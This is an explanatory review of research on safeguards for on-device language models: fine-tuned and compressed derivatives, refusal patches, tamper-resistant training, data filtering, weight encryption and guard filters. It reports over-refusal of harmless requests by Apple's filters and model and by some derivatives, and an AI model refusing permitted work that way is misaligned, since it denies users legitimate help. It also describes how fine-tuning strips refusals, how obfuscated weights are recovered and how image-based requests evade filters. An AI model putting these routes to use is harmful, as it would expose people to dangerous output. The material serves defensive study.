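| Safety on harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
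| Safety on cyberattack requests | 61.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 |

The Llama derivatives were on average 4.9 points less safe than their original, while the Qwen derivatives were about as safe as theirs but refused many more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi deliberately included unsafe variants, such as a Llama derivative with its refusals removed and a Qwen derivative trained on harmful data, so these averages do not isolate the effect of harmless fine-tuning. They also counted Meta's pretrained Llama, the version before instruction training, as a derivative. It scored 17.5 points below the original, the largest gap in the group.

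Excluding the pretrained model and the copy with its refusals removed, the other six Llama derivatives lost an average of 3.3 points. Most of that loss comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, which lost 14.2 points. The other five lost 1.1 points on average, and one of them became 6.2 points safer.

The Qwen average hides even larger differences between models. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points. A model fine-tuned to call software functions gained 18.5, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by almost 30, so it apparently became more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

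Small differences in these scores mean little. The Llama copy with its refusals deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points, while a copy fine-tuned for programming lost 3.1. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Losses of 13 or 14 points are harder to dismiss and suggest that a few fine-tuned copies become much less safe while most change little.

An app developer choosing among such copies would have trouble telling which ones have weakened safeguards. Han and Takahashi found that a model's stated purpose and the safety notes in its documentation were no substitute for testing it. Comparing the model's internal refusal signal with the original's did not help much either. Their sample overrepresents well-documented models, so it cannot be used to estimate how common large safety losses are among the thousands of derivatives online.

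### A patch that strengthens refusals

Han and Takahashi propose a repair that needs no further training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record its internal signals just before it begins to answer. Subtracting the average signal for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of request. They scale v to a length of one and change selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned copy:

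new W = W + λ v (vᵀW)

Here W is a weight matrix, λ sets the strength of the change, and each layer has its own direction v. The patch multiplies the part of the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the main version for small models, λ is 0.2, so the signal that marks a request as harmful becomes 20% stronger.

Computing the directions takes one or two minutes on an older data-center graphics processor. The result is an ordinary adapter file that a developer can add to or remove from any copy in the same family.

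The patch raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8, but lowered their score for answering harmless requests by 2.1 points. For the Qwen derivatives, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and resistance to cyberattack requests by 9. The score for answering harmless requests fell further, by 7.6 points, in derivatives of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model. Three of the eight Llama derivatives had a lower average across all four measures with the patch than without it.

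Some of the apparent gains were superficial. In one case the judges changed their verdict from compliance to refusal even though both answers began almost identically. The researchers computed the directions from other prompts in the benchmarks they used for scoring, which probably made the patch look more effective than it would be on unfamiliar requests. They also did not test the patch against jailbreaks tailored to the patched model.

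The patch is easy to try for a developer who has weakened a model's safeguards by accident, as long as the developer tests the result. It does not protect against a user who wants the refusals gone, because that user can remove the adapter. Han and Takahashi also warn that reversing the sign of the change would weaken refusals instead.

### Added vision and the Gemma generations

Developers usually add vision to a language model by connecting an image encoder and training the combined model on pictures and text. That training can change weights that the model also uses to refuse text requests, so the safeguards could weaken even for someone who never sends an image.

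*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found a pattern that might reflect this. Mitra tested one model from each of the four generations of Google's Gemma. A program combined 400 harmful requests with tactics such as role-play and disguises such as coded text, then kept altering the most successful attacks for 200 rounds. It ran three times against each model. Mitra then used a language model to judge what share of the final attacks had produced a harmful answer. Mitra also sent each model the 400 requests unaltered.

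| Model | Weights | Accepts images | Evolved attacks that succeeded | Plain requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | No | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | No | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | Yes | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Yes | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images and the easiest to attack. Mitra suggests that the changes needed for vision may have disrupted the effects of earlier safety training on text. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to attack, so adding vision does not inevitably weaken safeguards.

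The comparison cannot show whether adding vision caused Gemma 3's weakness, because Google also changed the size of the model between generations and may have changed the training data and the safety training. Mitra notes that a more capable model might also give the attack program more harmful answers to find. A better test would add vision to a copy of a language model, give both versions the same safety training and compare them.

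The measurements are also uncertain. The success rate against Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% across the three runs, all below Gemma 3's lowest rate of 32.9%. The six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, two of which separate the results completely, so chance alone would produce a separation this clear 10% of the time. Mitra withdrew an earlier claim of statistical significance after finding an error in the calculation.

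The judge's verdicts are another weak point. Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the judge had called harmful, and the larger model agreed on 34. Mitra also used only text attacks and did not test the small Gemma 4 models meant for phones, such as E2B, so the results cannot be used to judge whether a harmful request in a photograph would get past E2B's safeguards.

### Who tested Bonsai's refusals?

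A compressed model can reach phones without a published test of its refusals, as Bonsai 27B did. PrismML made it by compressing Alibaba's Qwen model into a one-bit version that fits on a phone. Any safety testing Alibaba did was on the original weights, not the one-bit version.

None of PrismML's 15 benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The model card for the laptop version lists its limitations, including its size and weaker performance on long programming tasks, but does not mention safety. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, a detailed summary of PrismML's white paper, describes tests of ability, speed, energy use and memory, but no safety tests. PrismML may have run safety tests that it did not publish.

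The scores that PrismML did publish are a poor substitute for a test of refusals because, as the company itself notes, compression can damage some abilities while sparing others. A conventionally compressed version of the same Qwen model scored 88.9 on a general knowledge test, close to the original's 93.4, but fell from 93.3 to 57.5 on competition mathematics. PrismML says this is why casual testing misses the damage. Compression could also weaken refusals while sparing other abilities, and only a test of refusals would reveal it.

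PrismML also does not follow Huang and colleagues' recommendation to keep the parts of a model that matter most for safety at 16 bits and compress only the rest. It compresses the whole language model and advertises that it makes no high-precision exceptions. This does not prove that Bonsai's refusals are weaker than the original model's, but it makes testing them more important.

Other work on Bonsai has checked different things. *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models* (2025), since extended to cover Bonsai, reports the laptop version's speed and memory use. OsaurusAI's *Bonsai 27b 1bit JANG* is a further conversion of PrismML's weights into another format. The checks on its page cover text, recall, images and video. In the video check, the model had to recognize red frames followed by blue ones.

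A basic test of refusals would take little computing time. The tester would send the same harmful requests to the original and the compressed copy and count how often each complied. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 15% would require about 700 requests per version. At 200 tokens per answer, that is 140,000 tokens per version. Neurohive reports that the phone version generates 104.8 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100, a data-center processor, so it would finish in about 22 minutes with thinking mode off. A fuller test would add jailbreaks, harmful requests in images, and harmless requests to check for excessive refusals.

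The best time to run such a test is before release, because copies spread quickly. The laptop version's page recorded 509,093 downloads in one month. PrismML has since replaced the first Bonsai models with Bonsai 2, but the old weights are still available. App developers who build on those weights can test the exact file they intend to ship, whether or not the law requires it.

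## Safeguards designed to survive or prevent modification

Deliberate retraining can remove a model's refusals, and compression or careless fine-tuning can weaken them. Developers can train refusals to withstand further training, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or store the weights where the phone's user cannot read or change them. In published tests, hardened refusals have failed against determined tampering. Filtering the training data has withstood tampering much longer, but it removes only specialized knowledge. Protecting the stored weights can work on a phone if nobody has published them.

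### Rehearsing the tampering

Ordinary refusal training takes no account of what later training might do to the model. Tamper-resistant training simulates that later training. The software makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples for a number of steps, each of which updates the weights slightly. It measures how harmful the copy has become and adjusts the original model so that the same tampering would do less damage. Then it discards the copy and starts again. In simplified form, the training minimizes

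loss = L_ordinary(θ) + λ × L_harm(T(θ))

Here θ is the model's weights and T(θ) is the weights after the simulated tampering. L_ordinary measures errors on ordinary tasks, L_harm measures harmfulness, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to ability. Training can lower the harm term by making the model worse at everything. The ordinary term is supposed to prevent this, but does not always.

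TAR trains a model against simulated tampering so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Booster, a related method, simulates a harmful update and penalizes weights that would let the model learn a lot from it. Circuit breaking instead trains the model so that harmful subjects produce scrambled internal signals.

Training a model to resist simulated tampering covers only the kinds of tampering that the developer simulated, and someone with the weights can try others or train for longer. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that papers proposing a defense often say it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers tested such defenses, the best held for only several hundred training steps.

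### TamperBench

Part of that gap arises because each research group tests its defense differently. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models, tampering with each one in nine ways. Two of these fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent accidental damage, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data. The ninth changed the model's internal signals while it was running, without changing its weights.

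The software tried 40 sets of training settings for each combination of model and tampering method, a total of 7,560 trials. For each combination, it kept the most harmful version whose score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, it could have chosen a model that complied with every request but was too badly damaged to be of much help. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B overall answered only 18% of the test questions correctly, down from 59%.

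A language model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. The score does not measure whether an answer is correct.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the tampering that affected each one most. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so removing the safeguards did not require an unusual technique.

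Ten of the models have between 0.6 and 4 billion weights and would fit on a phone with moderate compression. They were about as easy to alter as the larger ones. The table lists each model's average harmfulness after malicious tampering, according to a second scoring program that generally gave lower scores than the main one. "Base" models have only been pretrained.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
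|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training made the Qwen models slightly less harmful after tampering and the Llama models more harmful. The Llama models refused about equally often with and without post-training, and the post-trained ones seem to have scored higher for harmfulness because they wrote better answers. The small Qwen models' lower scores also depend partly on how much ability the models were allowed to lose. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss, harmfulness rose markedly for the models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights.

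The benchmark covers the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, so it has no direct result for Gemma 4 E2B. Two much larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored 0.86 and 0.93 in shorter tests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. These results do not suggest that being especially small or large makes a model resistant.

### What the defenses achieved

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened and published. TAR limited the damage most, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. However, it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 0.1.

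Some of that loss came from formatting, because TAR often left out the letter that the test required. When a language model graded the full answers instead, TAR's score rose to 0.24, still far below the original. TAR's benefit was larger under the second scoring program, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 rather than 0.76. TAR therefore makes a tampered model less harmful, but few people would choose to install a model that had lost so much ability.

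Another defense, CRL, extends circuit breaking by training the model to separate its internal signals for harmful text from those for harmless text. After malicious tampering, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL. But after fine-tuning on harmless data, it was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. CRL might help app developers adapt a model without accidentally weakening its refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. Two of the defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, yet average harmfulness after malicious tampering was at least 0.70. Four others changed average harmfulness after tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two post-trained models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

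These defenses used their developers' default settings, which may not have suited every model. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two of them against weaker tampering, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. In that test, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Under full-strength tampering, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with either defense, tuned or not.

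The weakened test resembles the situation of a developer who missed a few harmful examples in the training data. Someone who wants the refusals gone has no reason to stop after 64 steps or to use mostly harmless data. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defense can only make undoing them more burdensome. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

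### Filtering the training data

Removing refusals is so effective because the weights still contain the knowledge the model was refusing to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models that had never acquired that knowledge. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from unfiltered text, and others from text with most of the material on hazardous biology removed. At 4 bits per weight, a model of this size would take up about 3.5 GB, small enough for some phones.

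The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then classified the rest as either hazardous biology or harmless material that used the same vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

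The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list had flagged, including many harmless ones. The removed documents made up 8.42% of the main training phase's documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase that emphasized instructions and specialized subjects.

To avoid using dangerous questions, the researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of related biology. Always picking the longest of the four options would score 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them.

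On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. Any loss within biology is harder to judge. A filter that removes harmless papers along with hazardous ones could make a model less useful to biology students and researchers.

### How long the effect lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The training ran for roughly 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two data-center processors. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. They had held up more than ten times as long as earlier defenses added after pretraining.

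Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it soon made circuit breaking stop working. This difference makes sense if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights. Almost any further training may disturb the suppression, but unrelated text cannot teach a model the hazardous facts it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone equipped to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers suggest that finding good training material may be the greater obstacle. The creators of the biology test and its companion datasets said they cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

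That obstacle stops most individuals, but only until someone overcomes it and shares the retrained weights. Anyone can then download them, just as people now download copies with the refusals removed.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false information about hazardous biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text familiarized the models with the subject and helped them guess.

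### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, and the combined defenses resisted several other attacks better than either did alone. But none of the defenses, alone or combined, worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

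This limitation matters for phones because local models can increasingly use search tools and read documents or photographs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can read it without a model, so the model may add little. It could still help by explaining the document or combining it with others. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, and that nobody appears to have tested whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject also search less effectively.

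### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering suits harms that depend on precise technical knowledge found in a small share of documents. Biological weapons are the best-studied example. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing whole areas of science or engineering can have a lasting effect, but that removing narrower scientific topics has not had one.

Filtering training data does much less to prevent harms that require no rare knowledge. A model can write fraudulent or harassing messages using the same language skills it needs for ordinary correspondence. Experiments that removed toxic text from training data did not consistently make models harder to alter, and they left some models less resistant to hostile prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some exposure to harmful behavior to recognize and avoid it.

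Computer security is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from finding software weaknesses for an attacker could also prevent it from helping a programmer fix them. It is still unclear how well filtering can block the first use while preserving the second.

Filtering's success with biology may not carry over to every model either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI did the filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* models handled only text, were not trained as chat assistants and were weaker than other models of their size. A multimodal model would also need a filter for images and sound, and a more capable one might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter missed.

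Developers rarely publish enough detail to settle such questions. In 2025 several leading companies said they filtered hazardous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had specified what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. An app developer who chooses an open model because of such a statement cannot tell how much protection the filtering provides.

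### Encrypting the weights

Someone who cannot read a model's weights cannot fine-tune them. Apple lets app developers encrypt the models they ship, as Pastuszak (2026) describes in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. Apple's programming software encrypts the model and uploads the key to Apple's servers. The phone downloads the key when the user first opens the app, and FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, manages the decryption. Anyone who copies the model file from the app gets unreadable data.

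Encryption protects a file in storage, but an ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights to compute an answer. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) reports that researchers recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps whose machine-learning features they managed to activate. The apps encrypted the files but did not adequately protect the decrypted models in memory. These results are old and concern small models for single tasks, but any system that decrypts weights into ordinary memory has the same weakness.

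Phone makers do not encrypt everything they install. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports readable weights in 368 of 1,137 files from Apple's single-task system models. This finding does not extend to Apple's language model.

### Running a model in protected hardware

Many phone chips have a protected zone for sensitive work such as handling encryption keys. On chips that use Arm's TrustZone, the zone runs its own small operating system, and the hardware prevents apps and the main operating system from reading the zone's memory. If the phone both decrypts the model's weights and runs the model inside the zone, the decrypted weights never enter ordinary memory, even if an attacker controls the main operating system.

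These zones were not designed for language models. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each needs about 8 GB, and reserving that much memory permanently would leave too little for other apps. Loading the model for each request saves memory but adds up to 11.6 seconds before the first token. They also normally have no access to the NPU, and without it a test board took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

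*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids most of these delays. The system takes memory from the rest of the device when a request arrives and returns it afterward. Because a model uses its layers in a fixed order, the system can compute with the first layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. A small program inside the zone takes control of the NPU for the protected work and then releases it.

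Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a development board with 16 GB of memory. They compared their system with an unprotected one that also loaded the model from storage for each request. On realistic tasks, protection lengthened the wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3% on average and slowed text generation by 1.3% to 4.9%. Other programs ran up to 6.7% slower while the protected model processed its prompt.

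The comparison is less favorable if an unprotected model is already in memory. For short prompts, Wang and colleagues measured overheads of up to 8.5 times in the time to the first token, because loading the weights took longer than processing the prompt. For 512-token prompts, the overhead was 13% to 19%. Keeping some of the weights in protected memory between requests shortens the wait but leaves less memory for other apps.

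The design does not protect against physical attacks on the memory chips, and it depends on the software inside the zone being sound. Wang and colleagues also excluded attacks that infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, though they knew of no case in which such an attack had recovered a phone model's weights.

### Disguising the weights

Many other systems try to avoid running the whole model in the protected zone. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, describes some that divide the work between protected and ordinary hardware. In one common approach, the zone disguises the weights before sending them to a faster, unprotected processor, then corrects the answer that comes back.

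Suppose X is the input to a layer, W is its secret weight matrix and R is a random matrix known only inside the zone. The fast processor receives W + R and multiplies it by X. The zone then subtracts XR:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

The result is correct, and the fast processor never receives W itself. But if every entry of R is random, computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so delegating the multiplication saves the zone no work. Practical systems therefore use a simpler R, such as a matrix with few nonzero entries, or shuffle and rescale the columns of W.

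That simplicity weakens the disguise. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that several published systems rely on combinations of four such operations. All of these combinations preserve some of the original weights' structure. The researchers used one attack method to build close substitutes for models that these systems were supposed to protect.

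Zhou and colleagues assume in their attack that the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, as it would be in many apps built on open weights. They also added two operations to the disguise that defeated their own attack, but they do not claim that the improved disguise would resist attacks designed specifically against it.

### Why open weights are different

Protected hardware suits a system model well because the phone's maker controls the chip's startup process, the operating system and the updates, so it can release the key only to approved software. If users cannot alter the weights, the company's safety tests remain relevant to the copy on the phone. A user could still try a jailbreak, since protecting the weights does not make the model's refusals more reliable.

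Encrypting an open-weight model would not restrict access to it, because the weights are public and every user would receive the key. An app developer can encrypt a privately fine-tuned version, but this protects only the developer's changes, since anyone can still get the original model.

Casper and colleagues consider several arrangements between closed and open release. A developer could tie a model to approved hardware, but the specialized equipment would exclude many users. A developer could also use homomorphic encryption to publish encrypted weights that work only with encrypted inputs. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Gemma 4 E2B has 5 billion. Casper and colleagues expect both methods to be useful only in niche applications.

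A developer could also put most of a model on the phone and keep some layers on a server. The developer could then refuse service to someone who misused the model, as long as nobody reconstructed the missing layers. But the phone would have to contact the server for every token, so the model would be slower and would not work offline. Casper and colleagues see such arrangements as possible steps before a full release, while a developer can still watch for problems and change its plans.

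## Safety filters that run on the phone

Developers can also put a safeguard outside the main model, where changes to that model's weights do not affect it. One such safeguard is a guard model, a separate, usually smaller model that labels a request, an answer or both as safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the surrounding software withholds the answer and shows a fixed refusal.

A guard model has its own weights, so it keeps working after compression or fine-tuning has weakened the main model's refusals. It blocks answers but, unlike usage monitoring, does not report them unless the phone maker connects it to a reporting system.

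An input check runs before the main model and can use only the request. An output check examines the finished answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) argue that local models shift responsibility for such checks from model providers to app developers. In their system, which answers questions from retrieved documents, the output check made the right decision 96.0% of the time with the retrieved evidence and 69.5% of the time without it.

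### What a second model costs

Running two models takes more memory and computation than running one. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, measured the extra memory and computation for models compressed to 4 bits. They paired a Llama model of 1 billion weights with a guard model of the same size and gave it harmful requests from a standard collection. Adding the guard raised the share of safe answers from 71% to 99%. A larger guard from the same family graded the answers, so it may make the same mistakes as the smaller one.

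The guard doubled the memory requirement and raised the computation per token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations. It also could not check an answer until the answer was complete, so the user had to wait longer to read anything.

Alfarra and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, propose placing 100 learned lists of numbers, called soft prompts, ahead of the user's request to the main model. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model keeps the answers the guard would accept and replaces the others with a refusal. On two of the models, this improved the safety score by 20% while adding less than 10% to computation and less than 1% to memory use.

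The soft prompts made the model slightly less useful. On a phone with a recent Snapdragon chip, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 52.5 to 48.5, and its score for following instructions fell from 68.9 to 65.4. The method also lacks the independence of a separate guard, because the main model has to produce the refusal itself.

### Apple's safety process

Apple limits the computing resources its safety filters need by using guard models far smaller than its main model. Simon found a separate safety process running alongside the main model on a Mac. It held two models of 300 million weights each, a safety classifier and an image guard, which share their own tokenizer.

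Two seconds after a long request, the safety process occupied 0.7 GiB of the 2.0 GiB of memory that the two processes used together. At 16 bits per weight, two models of this size would need 1.2 GB, so Apple probably compresses them. The system log also contained the names of a text sanitizer, a list of forbidden output tokens and an output safety configuration, but not the name of the process that runs them.

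Simon observed the processes, their memory use and the names of their parts, and inferred from the names that the two small models screen requests. Apple's talk for developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), broadly supports this. In it, an Apple engineer explained that the guardrails check both input and output. The input check covers the user's prompt, the app's instructions and the model's calls to tools. The output check is meant to catch harmful answers even when someone writes a prompt to evade the input check. The talk covered the previous year's system, so it cannot confirm how the parts on Simon's Mac fit together.

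Keeping the safety models separate from the main model has several likely benefits. Simon points out that Apple can update the safety models without changing the main one. Apple can also compress or retrain the main model without weakening the filter. A prompt that gets around the main model's refusals still has to get past models with different weights and different training. These benefits follow from the design, but it is an inference that Apple chose it for these reasons. The drawback is that the safety process takes up about a third of the memory.

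Apple also uses guardrail models specific to each language, and native speakers help refine the tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Otherwise, a filter could miss threats or block innocent phrases in some languages.

### Harmless requests that Apple's filters block

Developers began reporting false blocks while Apple was still testing the first version of its framework in 2025. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer found that the guardrails rejected many mainstream political news articles. Another, who was building a camping assistant, said that more than half of the prompts failed, including questions about purifying water. In one test version, the filter blocked "What is the capital of France?" but allowed the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next version accepted both kinds of question.

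An Apple employee apologized in the thread and suggested Apple's permissive setting for apps that summarize existing text. This setting turns the guardrails off, although the main model may still refuse. The employee also asked developers to send in prompts that the filter had wrongly blocked.

Apple has since tried to make the filters less sensitive. Its engineers said in *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) that iOS 26.4 had included adjustments to reduce false positives and that iOS 27 would include further adjustments. They did not say how often the filters had blocked harmless requests before or after the iOS 26.4 change.

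Complaints continued during testing of iOS 27. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reported that the filter blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request for information about a professional snooker player. The permissive setting fixed this for plain text but not for structured output, which the app needed to fill in a player card. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* had already described the same limitation.

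A false block can also disable an app's own safety feature. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes an app that asks people to talk through why they want to open social media. The app uses Apple's model to judge whether someone is in deep distress, so it can display crisis resources. The guardrails often block the model's response, so the app cannot tell who needs help.

Some refusals come from the main model rather than the filter. In a thread headed *Foundation Models*, developers testing iOS 27 reported that the model declined harmless health and journaling prompts without a guardrail error. Loosening the filter would not prevent these refusals. Forum posts cannot show how common either problem is, because developers seldom post when everything works.

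### Filters that developers can add

Apple's engineers said developers remain responsible for what their apps do, and compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes line up. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. In practice, both may miss the same difficult requests, and each added filter wrongly flags some harmless ones.

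ShieldGemma 2 is an open-weight filter for images, with 4 billion weights. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, it covers sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. A developer supplies an image and a written policy, and the software asks the model whether the image violates the policy. In simplified form, the result is

score = p(Yes) ÷ (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.3, the score is 0.67. An app that blocks everything above 0.5 would reject the image, while one with a threshold of 0.8 would accept it.

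ShieldGemma 2 caught 90% to 92% of the harmful images in Google's own test, which used about 500 images per category. The published figures imply that it also flagged roughly 8% to 10% of the acceptable ones. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports false alarm rates of 11.3% for dangerous content and 4.1% for violence on images from an outside collection, which Google relabeled to match its policies.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator is the same size but checks a request, an accompanying image and the main model's answer together. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, measure detection with the F1 score, which is high only when a filter catches most harmful items and most of its alarms are correct. Nemotron scored 0.90 and 0.71 on two collections of requests that combine text and images, while Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights,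 scored 0.65 and 0.61.

The Nvidia model wrongly flagged an average of 3.0% of items in three collections of harmless images. Most of its mistakes involved documents, which can resemble private information. That is a drawback on a phone, where people often photograph forms and letters. The model's detection rate on multilingual text also ranged from 94% on one test to 56% on another.

LiteLMGuard is much smaller, with 15 million weights, and checks only the text of a request. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) ran it on three phones, where it added an average delay of about 135 milliseconds. On their own dataset, it missed no more than 2.9% of the prompts a model should decline and wrongly blocked no more than 2.9% of the others.

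Nakka and colleagues also tested LiteLMGuard with seven small models on 170 harmful requests, both plain and rewritten as jailbreaks. Without a filter, three of the models answered more than 80% of the plain requests. LiteLMGuard reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. These tests contained no harmless requests, so the only evidence on false alarms comes from the dataset that also supplied the filter's training examples.

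One reason to use a separate filter is that someone can prepare a model to behave safely at full precision but give harmful answers once compressed. Users who download the compressed version get no warning. LiteLMGuard does not use the main model's weights, so it can block a harmful prompt before it reaches such a model.

| Filter | Weights | What it checks | Detection | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
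| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | One image | 90–92% | About 8–10% | Not listed |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | Request, one image and answer together | F1 of 0.71 and 0.90 | 3.0% | 76 ms on a data-center processor |
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | Text of the request | At least 97% | At most 2.9% | About 135 ms on phones |

The filters were tested differently, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Their delays are not comparable either. A check of 700 tokens would take about half a second, plus the time to encode the image, at the reading speed Dong and Jiang measured on a phone for a model with 4 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, either of the larger filters would also need about 2 GB of memory, a third of what is available to AI models on a 12 GB iPhone.

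### Harm that depends on an image

Filters that check text and images separately can miss a request that anyone looking at the screen would recognize as dangerous. Suppose someone photographs a bomb in a museum display and asks, "How do I make one of these?" The text filter receives only the question, which would be harmless if the photograph were of a birdhouse. The image filter receives only a picture of a museum exhibit. To recognize the danger, a filter has to process the question and the picture together.

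A user can also write a harmful request on paper, photograph it and type "Answer the question in the picture". This kind of request is outside the scope of ShieldGemma 2, a filter that Google designed to judge single images, not conversations that mix pictures and words or images whose meaning depends on overlaid text.

A guard model that accepts images may still be unable to judge them. *SingGuard* (2026) tested several guards on pictures without accompanying text. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, had an F1 score of 0.0025 for weapons and 0.19 for violence. Hateful memes were the hardest category for every model, because the offense often depends on the caption, the picture and knowledge of the group it targets.

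Pictures that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 caught only 9.4% of harmful combinations when the images were joined together. InternVL3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion weights, caught 61.0%, though it also wrongly flagged 7.7% of the safe combinations. It is smaller than Llama Guard 4, so size alone does not explain the difference between them. The best model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 71.4%.

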